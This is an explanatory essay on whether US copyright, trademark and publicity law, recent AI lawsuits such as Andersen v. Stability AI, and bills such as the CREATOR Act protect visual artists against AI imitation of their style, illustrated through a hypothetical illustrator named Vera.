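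Chhabria, however, considered dilution the most promising theory. "Indirect substitution is still substitution", he wrote. If a reader buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one, the human author has lost a sale, even if the two books don't share a sentence. The authors still lost the case because they had barely argued the point. Winters and Mechling (2025), two lawyers who summarised the ruling, report that any "meaningful evidence" of dilution would have allowed the case to continue.

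Chhabria's discussion of dilution therefore did not decide the case, and other judges are free to ignore it. He acknowledged that the theory had never made a difference in an earlier case. According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025), the theory also departs from *Campbell*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision about a rap parody, which limited the fourth fair use factor to market substitution.

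Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, drew four questions from Chhabria's opinion for future plaintiffs to answer:

1. Can the model produce competing books now, or will it soon?
2. Do those books compete in the same markets as the plaintiffs' books?
3. How much do they reduce sales, and is the effect likely to grow?
4. How would the threat differ if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books?

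The last of these is especially difficult for an individual artist. If the developer had left out Vera's pictures, the generator would still produce thousands of harbour scenes, so she could hardly blame that competition on the copying of her work. Her argument is stronger for pictures that imitate her line and palette, because the model would probably imitate her less well without copies of her work. Imitation of her style therefore gives her a link between the copying and the harm, which dilution in general does not.

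Chhabria expected a distinctive style to protect an author. He thought Agatha Christie's readers would stay loyal, but that a flood of AI-generated books might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers.

### The later cases

In September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled on a different kind of AI, a legal search engine that Ross Intelligence had trained on Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use, because Ross used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete directly with it. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

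According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that Ross's product was not generative. A search engine built to replace one particular product also differs from large numbers of AI-generated romance novels. But the case may still help artists, because Ross's search engine showed its users passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and not Westlaw's headnotes. If competition from that product can weigh against fair use, it is harder to argue that a developer's output matters only when it contains what the developer copied.

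The dispute over dilution is now most active in New York, where one court is handling the claims of news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outside groups, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither. At least 44 discuss dilution. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs against the theory, and on 20 November 2026 she still treated the question as open.

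### Would dilution protect style by another route?

The argument that imitation of Vera's style should count against the developer has five steps:

1. The developer copied her protected pictures without permission, so it needs a defence.
2. To decide whether the copying was fair, a court must consider its effect on the market for those pictures.
3. The copying enables the model to make competing pictures, including pictures in her style.
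4. That competition costs her sales or commissions.
5. The loss counts even if none of the competing pictures infringes.

The fourth step is a matter of evidence. Most of the legal dispute is about the third and fifth.

The Department of Justice, which told the New York court that the United States has a strong interest in a competitive AI industry, disputes both. Against the third, it argues that training and output are separate uses and that a court must judge them separately. The public sees nothing when a book is copied into a training set, so in the department's view it cannot replace a sale.

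The department disputes the fifth step, arguing that a loss counts only when the new work substitutes for the author's protected expression. Its best support is the Second Circuit's 2015 decision on Google Books. Google had scanned whole books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. The court accepted that a snippet might sometimes lose an author a sale, such as when a reader needed only one fact from the book, but it did not count that loss because copyright does not protect facts. Copyright does not protect style either, so by the same reasoning a sale that Vera loses to an imitation of her style would not count. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued similarly in its brief that if readers choose non-infringing AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*, its author has no right to keep those books off the market.

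Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that "humans read; AI systems copy". If a thousand people read Barbara Cartland and then write romances, they compete with her but have copied nothing, so no court reaches the fourth factor. An AI developer has copied and is asking the court to excuse it. On this view, the court is judging the consequences of that copying, which matter even if nobody owns the style.

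This reply largely answers the complaint that dilution would turn style into property. Even if the theory succeeded, Vera could not stop another illustrator from drawing harbours in her broken line. It also would not help her against a developer that had trained only on licensed pictures by her imitators, although that developer's market for desert pictures might look the same. It would improve her chances of winning a case about copies of her own pictures.

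The reply is less successful against the Google Books decision. Google had also copied whole works without permission, yet the court disregarded some of the resulting losses, so admitted copying does not make every later loss relevant. Chhabria relied on scale, writing that no other use came near AI training's potential to flood a market. Scale can explain why the loss might be enormous, but it does less to explain why a kind of loss that would not count when small should count when large.

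The department's own example has the opposite weakness. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department says that, by Chhabria's logic, she should have owed Hemingway something every time she published. The example is well chosen because typing out a story is copying. But under the dilution theory, her later books would not infringe. They would only be evidence in a dispute over the typed pages, and one novelist cannot flood a market. It is still uncomfortable that they would be evidence at all, and a court that accepts dilution will have to say how much competition is enough to count as market harm.

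The New York plaintiffs have a harder legal argument than the *Kadrey* authors had, because Second Circuit precedent binds their court. But proof may be easier for them than it was for the *Kadrey* authors, who lost in California for lack of evidence. The Copyright Office cites a 2024 Second Circuit decision under which copyright owners may have to identify the relevant markets but need not supply their own data, because the defendant has to prove fair use.

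### What readers preferred

The most direct evidence on imitation comes from an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues with 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and models received the same instructions, which consisted of twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

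The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had been asked to emulate. Readers saw a human and a machine passage side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style or, in a separate task, the better written one. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 choices.

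The table gives the results as odds ratios. Readers favoured the machine where the figure is above 1 and the human writer where it is below 1.

| How the model imitated the author | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| From instructions and samples | General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| After fine-tuning on the author's books | Trained writers | 8.16 | 1.87 |
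| After fine-tuning on the author's books | General readers | 16.65 | 5.42 |

When the models were given only instructions, trained writers strongly preferred the human writing, and general readers had no clear preference on style. After fine-tuning, trained writers chose the machine's text about 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, and general readers did so about 80% and 70% of the time. The machine's text won most of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors. Its passages shared little wording with the originals, so they imitated the authors' style rather than reproducing their text. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81. The writers in the study would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although the machine's text would still need a good deal of editing.

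These results are strong evidence for the third step of the argument, that copying an author's books can enable a model to imitate her convincingly. They are much weaker evidence of lost sales. The model competed against hired imitators, not Han Kang or Rushdie, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would buy an imitation instead of the real author's next book. The researchers argue that their findings contradict Chhabria's view that a distinctive style protects an author, but Christie's readers may want a book by Christie, and participants in the experiment saw no names, prices or whole books. General readers also agreed very little with one another about quality.

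The type of training matters too. The clearest victories came from models fine-tuned on a single author, whereas the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* complained about a general model trained on a huge mix of books. The researchers accept that the fair use argument is stronger for a general model. However, the general models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may well imitate better from instructions alone.

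The experiment also cannot show what has happened to illustrators. Vera could share her financial records, but a fall in her commissions would not prove that imitation caused it. Her clients might have cut their budgets, or turned to generated pictures that look nothing like hers. A more convincing study would track the earnings of artists whose names in a prompt reliably produce their style, and compare them with similar artists whose names do not. If both groups lost the same amount, general competition from AI would be the more likely explanation. The Copyright Office's own discussion of dilution relied largely on comments from artists, unions and companies with a stake in the answer.

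Chakrabarty and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers could train general models on copyrighted books if they stopped the models from imitating individual authors, except in parody. The researchers concede that users can get around such blocks by rewording their requests.

The Copyright Office listed instructions against imitating living artists among the safeguards that might help a developer under the third factor, the amount taken. They seem more relevant to the fourth, market harm, because blocking imitation of a style reduces the competition that dilution theory treats as harm but does little to keep protected expression from the public. If courts accept dilution, a developer whose product refuses prompts containing Vera's name could cite the refusal in its defence.

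## Can other laws protect an artist's name or recognisable look?

Outside copyright, Vera's best case is over the mountain railway, which the user sold as her work. The American laws that might help her are false endorsement, trade dress and the right of publicity. They protect a person's identity, or buyers' ability to tell whose goods they are buying. Artists have tried to use all three to protect the way they draw, with little success so far.

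### What each claim requires

False endorsement is a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Under the test in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, an August 2024 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Vera would need a protectable interest in a mark, which can be her own name. She would also have to show that the defendant's use of it was likely to confuse consumers about whether she made or approved the product. How the picture looks is secondary, because a crayon drawing of a railway by somebody who had never seen her work would be just as misleading if it carried her name.

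Trade dress is the overall look of a product or its packaging, such as the curved Coca-Cola bottle. The law protects it when buyers take it as a sign of who made the product. A claimant must identify the concrete elements of the look and show that it is distinctive, that it is not functional and that confusion is likely. Claimants usually show distinctiveness by proving "secondary meaning", which is the connection buyers make between a look and a single source. Surveys, long exclusive use, sales figures and deliberate copying can help to prove it. To decide whether a look is functional, courts consider factors such as whether it gives a practical advantage and whether competitors have other designs available. Vera might commission a survey that shows print buyers an unsigned picture of a harbour in rust and green and asks who drew it. If most of them named her, she would have some evidence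 of secondary meaning.

A right of publicity claim doesn't require proof of confusion. In an earlier order in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) said that under California's judge-made version of the right, a claimant must prove that the defendant used her identity, that it took her name or likeness for its own advantage without her consent, and that she suffered an injury. A separate California statute also requires the use to be knowing and directly connected to a commercial purpose. A defendant may argue that it added enough creative material of its own to make something more than an imitation of a celebrity.

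### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

Sarah Andersen, who draws the comic *Sarah's Scribbles*, sued in January 2023 with the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. Seven others, including Greg Rutkowski, joined later. They are suing Stability AI and three other companies on behalf of artists generally. The other three are Runway AI, which allegedly helped train Stable Diffusion; DeviantArt, an online gallery that offers a generator based on it; and Midjourney, which sells an image generator that runs on the chat service Discord.

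On 30 October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed every claim except the one that Stability had copied pictures for training. The artists had argued that prompts asking for pictures "in the style of" an artist violated their right of publicity by taking their "artistic identities". In later briefs they narrowed this to a claim that the companies had used their names in advertising. Orrick found no facts in the complaint showing that any company had advertised with any of the three artists' names.

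He also saw a possible contradiction, because the artists said that people might take the generated pictures for theirs but had conceded that no output was likely to closely match any training image. The contradiction looks weaker than he suggested, since the desert market could pass for one of Vera's pictures without matching any of them.

Two footnotes in the 2023 order are more useful to later claimants than the dismissal itself. In one, Orrick noted that the artists based their publicity claims on the companies' advertising and their decision to build products that respond to names, not on users typing the artists' names into prompts. In the other, he wrote that the companies had made "a strong showing of preemption" against any publicity claim based on style. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress made copyright a federal matter, so a state cannot use publicity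 law to give Vera equivalent control over pictures. A claim limited to her name might survive. The artists did not test this point, and by February 2024 they had abandoned their publicity claims, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Publicity Claims Fall Within Exception to Anti-SLAPP Statute* (2024).

They replaced those claims with trademark claims against Midjourney, which the facts supported better. David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, had posted a Discord link to a spreadsheet of about 4,700 artists' names, which he called "our style list". It included Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye. They said Holz had promoted the list as a guide to the styles the product could produce, and that Midjourney's public "showcase" included pictures users had made with the artists' names.

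Midjourney replied that nothing about the list was false, since its product did recognise those artists' work. Holz had also written in the same discussion that the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", the latter a fantasy card game. In the August 2024 order, Orrick declined to consider that message so early in the case. He left the question of whether a reasonable consumer would think the artists had endorsed the product to a later hearing.

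The list alone seems weak evidence of endorsement, because few people who see 4,700 names in a spreadsheet will suppose that all those artists signed up. The showcase may be stronger evidence, because it put particular names beside particular pictures. Midjourney can also cite *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), in which the Ninth Circuit let a perfume seller truthfully advertise its scent as a copy of Chanel's. Orrick distinguished that case because nobody in it had alleged confusion about sponsorship. But a company that said its product imitates Vera, and that Vera has no connection with the company, would be close to the perfume seller's position.

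The trade dress claim comes nearer to a claim over style. The five artists described the look that each of them claimed:

- Andersen's work is "simple, cartoony, and often strictly in black and white".
- Ortiz mixes classical realism and impressionism, often with macabre or surreal themes.
- Brom paints gritty, dark fantasy that combines classical realism with gothic and counterculture aesthetics.
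- Rutkowski paints "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style".
- Kaye draws three-panel black-and-white comics about her life, loosely inked with a thin pen of fixed width.

Orrick agreed that some of these descriptions were vague and possibly too broad, and said nobody could own "gritty fantasy paintings". He still let the claim proceed because the artists had also described how Midjourney used their names and a component called CLIP, which matches pictures with text. They called CLIP a "trade dress database" that could recall and recreate each artist's look.

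At that stage a judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, so he decided only that the claim was plausible. The descriptions will be hard to defend at the next stage, because Rutkowski's, for example, would fit a great many fantasy book covers. The database argument also has a gap. The legal question is what buyers connect with an artist, but CLIP shows associations with a name that were learned from captions people wrote. Those associations are some evidence of how people label pictures, but they are a poor substitute for asking buyers.

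The copyright claims continue against all four companies, and the trademark claims against Midjourney alone. Orrick permanently dismissed the claims that the companies had removed copyright information and a contract claim against DeviantArt. On 28 September 2026, he moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027, as PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports. Class certification would let the artists sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and summary judgment would decide claims without a trial. There is no trial date. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays. On 6 October, he refused the parties' joint request for more time on one set of written questions.

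### Two decisions on painters' styles

Courts have "almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style, according to a leading trademark treatise cited by Midjourney. The best-known exception is *Romm Art v. Simcha* (1992). Romm Art distributed prints and posters by the Israeli painter Itzchak Tarkay, known for pictures of women in cafés. Simcha sold similar pictures by another artist. A federal judge in New York treated the look of Tarkay's café pictures as distinctive trade dress and ordered Simcha to stop selling the competing works while the case continued.

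Four years earlier, another federal judge in New York had reached the opposite result in *Hughes v. Design Look* (1988). Andy Warhol's estate tried to stop a company from selling a calendar of his pictures. The judge refused to block the sales because the estate had not shown that the pictures served as trademarks. People may recognise a Warhol instantly without taking it as a sign of who published the calendar. The estate's case was in one way stronger than a style claim, since the calendar reproduced actual Warhols rather than imitations.

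The facts explain part of the difference. Tarkay's distributor faced a competitor selling the same sort of print to the same sort of buyer, so a customer might easily buy the wrong one. His protected look also included a subject, women in cafés. *Romm Art* would therefore help Vera most against somebody selling pictures of harbours at night in her line and colours, and much less against the desert market, which shares only her manner with her work.

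*Hughes* is also the better guide today, because two later Supreme Court decisions have weakened *Romm Art*. In *Wal-Mart v. Samara* (2000), the Court held that a product's design is never distinctive in itself, so its owner must always prove secondary meaning. If a print's appearance counts as product design, a judge could no longer protect it simply because it is unusual. In *Dastar* (2003), the Court held that the "origin" of goods in the Lanham Act means whoever produced the physical goods, not the author of the ideas they contain. It warned against using trademark law to create a second kind of copyright that might never expire. Someone who sells his pictures of desert markets under his own name has told buyers the truth about origin in that sense.

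The same reasoning defeated a living artist's trademark claim in *Leigh v. Warner Bros* (1998). A photographer sued over a film company's use of an image resembling his own photograph. A Georgia federal court rejected the claim because the photograph identified him as an artist rather than any goods or services he sold. Orrick thought such cases did not readily fit the allegations about CLIP and the list of names, but he postponed the question until he had a full record.

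### Why singers have done better

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance", which she had recorded in the 1970s, for a car commercial. Her agent refused. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like the record as possible. People who heard the commercial told Midler they had thought it was her.

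In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Bette Midler could sue over an imitation of her voice. It held that California law forbids a seller to deliberately imitate a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face", the court wrote. The state's publicity statute did not help her, because it covered only the use of her actual voice and Ford had used another singer's.

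Tom Waits won a similar case, *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), over a radio advertisement for Doritos. He had long refused to do commercials, so the agency hired a musician who could reproduce his gravelly singing. A jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice. Frito-Lay argued that the jury might have confused his voice with his style, which anyone may imitate. The Ninth Circuit thought the judge's instructions had prevented that confusion. It also confirmed that a celebrity could bring a false endorsement claim over an imitated voice.

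Voices and visual styles differ partly in what audiences infer from them. A voice comes from one person's body, so a listener who recognises it assumes that the singer took part. A viewer who recognises Vera's drawing style may assume that she drew the picture, but may equally assume that a student or an admirer did, because people who look at pictures know that painters have always learned by imitation.

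The court in *Midler* reasoned that nobody can copyright a voice, because its sounds are not fixed in a tangible form, so state law could protect it without interfering with copyright. But Vera's broken line exists only in fixed pictures, which copyright covers. For the same reason, Orrick took seriously the argument that copyright law preempted the artists' claim to a right in their styles.

Neither point rules out a look identifying a person. In 1974, the Ninth Circuit let the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher sue over a cigarette commercial in which viewers could not make out his face but could recognise his car from its unusual markings, even though the advertiser had changed its number. Vera's lawyer would cite that case and ask why an ink line is different. One answer is that the driver was in the car, so viewers could tell from the markings who was in the picture, whereas they can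 tell from Vera's line, at most, who might have drawn it.

Vera's best chance would be a case with facts like Midler's. Suppose a hotel chain asked her to draw its advertisements, she declined, and the chain used a generator to make new harbour scenes that her followers took for hers. Hayuk made a similar complaint about Starbucks, but she sued for copyright infringement. A California court would have to decide whether the hotel chain had used Vera's identity or only her style, and *Midler* does not clearly settle that question. The decision covers only the imitation of a widely known voice in advertising, and an illustrator with a modest following might lose simply because she is not famous enough.

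A person's face is easier to protect than their style. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit refused to throw out a proposed class action by Kyland Young, a *Big Brother* runner-up, against the maker of Reface, an app that swaps users' faces with those of celebrities. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), Young claims that the app used his likeness in violation of California's publicity statute. Because his claim concerns his face, he doesn't have to argue that his style is part of his likeness.

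### New laws against digital replicas

Legislators have responded to AI imitation mostly by protecting faces and voices. The most important American proposal is the NO FAKES Act. It would require online platforms to remove AI deepfakes that the people shown in them had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight reports that the committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate.

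The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, would give everyone a property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, which could last for up to 70 years after death. It defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as a particular individual. The bill makes exceptions for news, parody, criticism and some historical works. The Senate Judiciary Committee later replaced this text with an amended version, but another 2026 draft, the committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), begins its definition of a digital replica with the same words.

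The desert market contains no image of Vera and no recording of her voice, so this definition does not cover it. Even artists who draw themselves would gain little from it. *Sarah's Scribbles* features a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt, but a cartoon is not a highly realistic likeness, so copyright in the character would protect Andersen better.

The introduced bill also limits liability for general-purpose tools. A company would be liable for offering a product only if it designed the product primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, if the product had little other commercial use, or if the company promoted it for that purpose. An ordinary image generator would usually meet none of these conditions. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, the bill would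 also override future state laws on digital replicas. A state law on artistic style would not obviously count as one, but copyright law could still preempt it.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices, including simulated ones, to the state's existing protection of people's names, photographs and likenesses. It also allows claims against anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission. The act would help a country singer whose voice had been cloned. It might help Vera if somebody used her name to sell prints, but it gives her no right over her line or palette.

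The Danish government published a draft amendment to its copyright law in July 2025, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. The draft would let people object when others share realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, and would let performers object to realistic digital imitations of their performances. The provision on performances comes closer to protecting style than anything in the two American texts, since much of what people recognise in a performance is its manner. But that provision would not cover a painter's style, because a painting is not a performance.

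### The Grammarly suit

A dispute over writing advice may be more relevant to artists' names than these bills are. The writing assistant Grammarly offered paying users a feature called "Expert Review", which responded to their writing with AI feedback "inspired by" well-known people, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. None of those listed appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

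The journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that a Grammarly feature included her name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). On 11 March 2026, she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York. Her complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Angwin, 2026) alleges that the company misappropriated the names and identities of hundreds of journalists and other writers. Grammarly has withdrawn the feature.

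Angwin also objects to the advice the software gave under her name. One suggestion was to add an anecdote about a fictional person. She points out in the Authors Guild's *Authors Sue Grammarly* that doing so could end a journalist's career. A bad imitation may therefore harm a person's reputation more than a good one, and copyright law does little to address that harm.

Angwin's case is in one respect stronger than the artists' case against Midjourney, because Grammarly chose the names and presented them to paying customers as part of the service. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) describes the issue as what happens when a person's identity "becomes part of what is being sold". Grammarly could reply that users would understand from "inspired by" that the feedback did not come from Angwin herself. That might weaken a claim based on confusion, but the right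 of publicity doesn't require confusion. If Grammarly had attributed the same advice to "an investigative editor", she would probably have no claim, however closely it followed her way of editing.

### Where Vera's name appears

Vera's position is weak if her name appears only in the prompt. The user knows that she did not draw the result, and nobody else sees the prompt. The artists in *Andersen* chose not to base their publicity claims on such prompts. Vera could argue that the developer profits by building a product that responds to her name, but no court has settled whether that counts as using her identity. The developer would answer that her name works as a description, as Monet's does when a teacher asks a class to paint like him. Companies that block artists' names in prompts are therefore blocking the use against which artists have the weakest legal claims.

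Her case is stronger if the developer uses her name in its advertising. An advertisement that says "Now draws like Vera" above a sample picture uses her name to sell a product without her consent, so she would have a good publicity claim without having to prove that anyone was confused. A false endorsement claim would depend partly on the wording and layout. A page devoted to her, with a portrait, would suggest her approval far more than her name in a long alphabetical list would. The developer would argue that it was truthfully describing what its product does. A menu of artists' names inside the product falls somewhere between a prompt and an advertisement, and the Grammarly suit may help to clarify which it is closer to.

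Her claim is strongest when her name is on the finished product, as with the mountain railway. An "in the style of Vera" label would be harder to challenge if buyers understood it correctly, though she could still object if her name was in large type and the rest was barely legible. Her claim would be mainly against the seller. To succeed against the developer as well, she would have to connect it with the false label, for example by showing that the developer had controlled or encouraged the sales.

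Even if the artist won outright on the use of her name, the seller could remove it, sign the picture of the mountain railway himself and put it back on sale.

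## What do artists ask for, and should the law grant it?

If the seller takes Vera's name off the mountain railway, he no longer deceives anyone, but he still imitates her style. Many artists object to the imitation too. "Stop copying my style" can mean several things. An artist may want companies to ask before they train on her pictures, to pay her, to credit her, to stop their products responding to her name, or to stop producing pictures that look like hers. She may want only some of these, and American law treats them differently.

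### What artists are asking for

Some of the largest protests have been about consent to training. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist on Marvel films and a plaintiff in *Andersen*, told a Senate subcommittee in written answers that she would prefer that nobody ever train AI on her work (*Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz*, 2023). She wanted companies to disclose their datasets, and artists to be able to sue for damages fixed by statute when a company trains on their work without permission. The Concept Art Association, a group for artists who design characters and settings for films and games, has raised money to lobby in Washington on the same issue. In early 2025, more than 6,500 people signed a letter that accused AI companies of "mass theft" and urged Christie's to cancel an auction of AI art (Wang and Turner Lee, *AI and the visual arts*, 2025).

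In November 2026 CNN spoke to more than a dozen artists, many of them worried about new terms of service at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The terms would have let automated software collect material from portfolios and online shops linked to business accounts, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Megan Wimberley, who founded Cowgirl Artists of America in Oklahoma, is deleting all her Meta accounts. In October she urged artists to stop posting for a "Meta blackout", according to InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of CNN's article. Meta postponed the change indefinitely on 5 November, but its existing terms still apply. Refusing consent by leaving is expensive for many of these artists, who found most of their clients through the sites.

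Whether the law requires consent depends on the unsettled question of fair use. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes the TRAIN Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in both houses of Congress that would let copyright owners inspect training records to find out whether a company used their work. The bill would not require the company to ask permission before using it.

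A consent rule may also give the decision to someone other than the artist. Hollie Mengert told the writer Andy Baio in 2022 that it felt invasive to find her name on a model trained on her illustrations, and that she would have said no if anyone had asked. But some of those illustrations showed characters owned by companies such as Disney. If the companies had agreed to the training, a rule based on copyright would have given Mengert no say over those pictures.

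Payment is easier to arrange than consent, and the two can conflict. Tim O'Brien, a board member of the Society of Illustrators, asked for both, along with accessible ways to challenge misuse, in the CNN article that BNN Bloomberg ran in Canada as *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Under a compulsory licence, one of the options before Congress, artists would be paid but would lose the right to refuse, so it would not satisfy Ortiz. In March 2026 the White House suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, as Giella reports. It also asked Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts. For now, a developer whose training is fair use owes Vera nothing unless it has a contract with her.

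The legal scholar Frank Pasquale and two co-authors have proposed a "learnright", a separate right to license works for machine learning. It would settle whether training needs permission without requiring a definition of style. Vera could refuse the licence or charge more for it, but a licensed model could still imitate her.

Of the things artists ask for, credit is the least explained. It could mean keeping Vera's name on her own pictures as they circulate. US law gives artists a narrow right to be named as the author of an original painting or a small signed edition, and Adobe, which makes Photoshop, promotes a technology that attaches an artist's identity to a digital file. Credit could also mean naming Vera beside the picture of the desert market, which might make things worse by leading people to think she drew it. Greg Rutkowski told *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that he feared a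 flood of AI art would soon make his own work hard to find online. His name was already attached to pictures he had not made, and putting it on more of them would have added to the problem.

Artists like Rutkowski are better served by the demand that products stop responding to their names. Ortiz argued that an image generator responds to her name only because the developer trained it on her work, and that companies then promoted their ability to imitate her. She asked for a federal right of publicity so that artists could prevent this commercial use of their names. In an opinion piece for CIPPIC, a student went further, suggesting that disallowing style prompts altogether could be in the public interest. Existing law helps Ortiz more when a company advertises with her name than when a user types it into a prompt.

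Few prominent artists demand a ban on all imitation. Ortiz accepted that copyright does not cover style. She distinguished style as a general approach, such as realism or fantasy art, from the particular way she approaches and makes her work. She said she had learned from other artists' styles in the first sense and hoped others would learn from hers. Even for style in the second sense, she asked for control over her name and her pictures, not ownership of the style. Other artists reject ownership more broadly. The American animator Nina Paley gave up the copyright in her film *Sita Sings the Blues* and campaigns against copyright itself, so she is unlikely to support a new right in style.

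Many complaints also involve more than style. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, told CNN that somebody had made AI versions of his paintings and listed them through fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram. He traced one account to Ho Chi Minh City but never learned who ran it. The artist Andrew Scott found AI videos on Instagram made from his original works. One had more than 50 million views, and the account continued after he complained. Both men may already have copyright claims, because the imitators started from particular works. Their difficulty is finding the people responsible and getting platforms to act, which a right in style would not by itself solve.

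### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists can also alter their pictures before posting them. Glaze, a free tool that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes that people hardly notice. Image models turn pictures into numbers, and the changes are meant to make those numbers describe a different style. Vera's ink drawing of a harbour might register as something closer to a thick oil painting. If somebody then fine-tunes a model on her altered pictures, the model should connect her name with oil paint and produce the wrong style.

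Nightshade, from the same group, interferes with what a model learns about the subjects of pictures. An altered picture of a boat still looks like a boat to a person, but it teaches the model to connect the word "boat" with something else, such as a cow. If a developer trains a model on enough of these pictures, the model may draw boats badly for everyone who uses it. Unlike Glaze, which is meant to protect the artist who uses it, Nightshade is meant to deter developers from taking pictures without permission.

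Neither tool can change copies of Vera's pictures that are already in a dataset. The alterations can also be visible, especially on areas of flat colour. Later research found that this kind of protection is unreliable and that determined imitators could often still copy the style. An artist who posts more of her work because she trusts Glaze may therefore be more exposed than if she had never used it.

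### From Adobe's proposal to the CREATOR Act

The most detailed proposal for a right in style came from Adobe, which sells AI tools. In July 2023 Dana Rao, then the company's general counsel, asked the Senate for a federal "anti-impersonation" law. It would let artists sue people who use AI to imitate their work intentionally and commercially (Rao, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*). Artists could claim fixed damages without proving how much money they had lost.

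Rao said this would address the unfairness of training a model on an artist's work and then using its output to displace her. But the proposal would make the impersonator liable, not the maker of the tool (Meyer, 2023, *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*). That suited Adobe, which had launched its own image generator, Firefly, four months earlier. Adobe was also testing a service in which customers would pay to generate pictures in a participating artist's style. A legal right would give customers more reason to buy such a licence. Adobe's interest helps to explain why the proposal put liability on the impersonator, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

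Three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill on these lines on 2 June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026) would give visual artists an exclusive right over "stylistic impersonation", which has three elements:

- Somebody made the picture wholly or materially with AI.
- The system or its user meant to emulate visual characteristics that the public associates with a particular artist. A prompt containing her name can prove this.
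- The picture reproduces a combination of those characteristics in a way likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for her work.

The word "or" in the last element means that Vera could sue over the desert market, sold honestly under the user's own name, if it was likely to affect her sales. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) describes a narrower target, someone who uses AI to "fake an artist's identity". That description fits the mountain railway, with its false label, but not the desert market. Vera would not have to match the desert market to any of her 200 pictures, so the bill would give her, against AI users, much of what copyright law denies her.

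A commercial user who intentionally imitated Vera could owe between $10,000 and $100,000 for each picture, and up to $150,000 if he had deliberately targeted her. He could owe these amounts even if he had sold only one print for $20.

AI developers would face much less risk. The provider of a general-purpose generator would be liable only if it had both configured the system to imitate a specific artist and expressly advertised that ability. Websites that host users' pictures would avoid liability if they promptly removed a picture after a valid complaint and had a policy of banning repeat offenders. Neither would have to monitor what users make. Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026) reports that Representative Beth Van Duyne, the bill's lead sponsor, said technology platforms largely supported it because one federal rule is easier to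 follow than many state laws.

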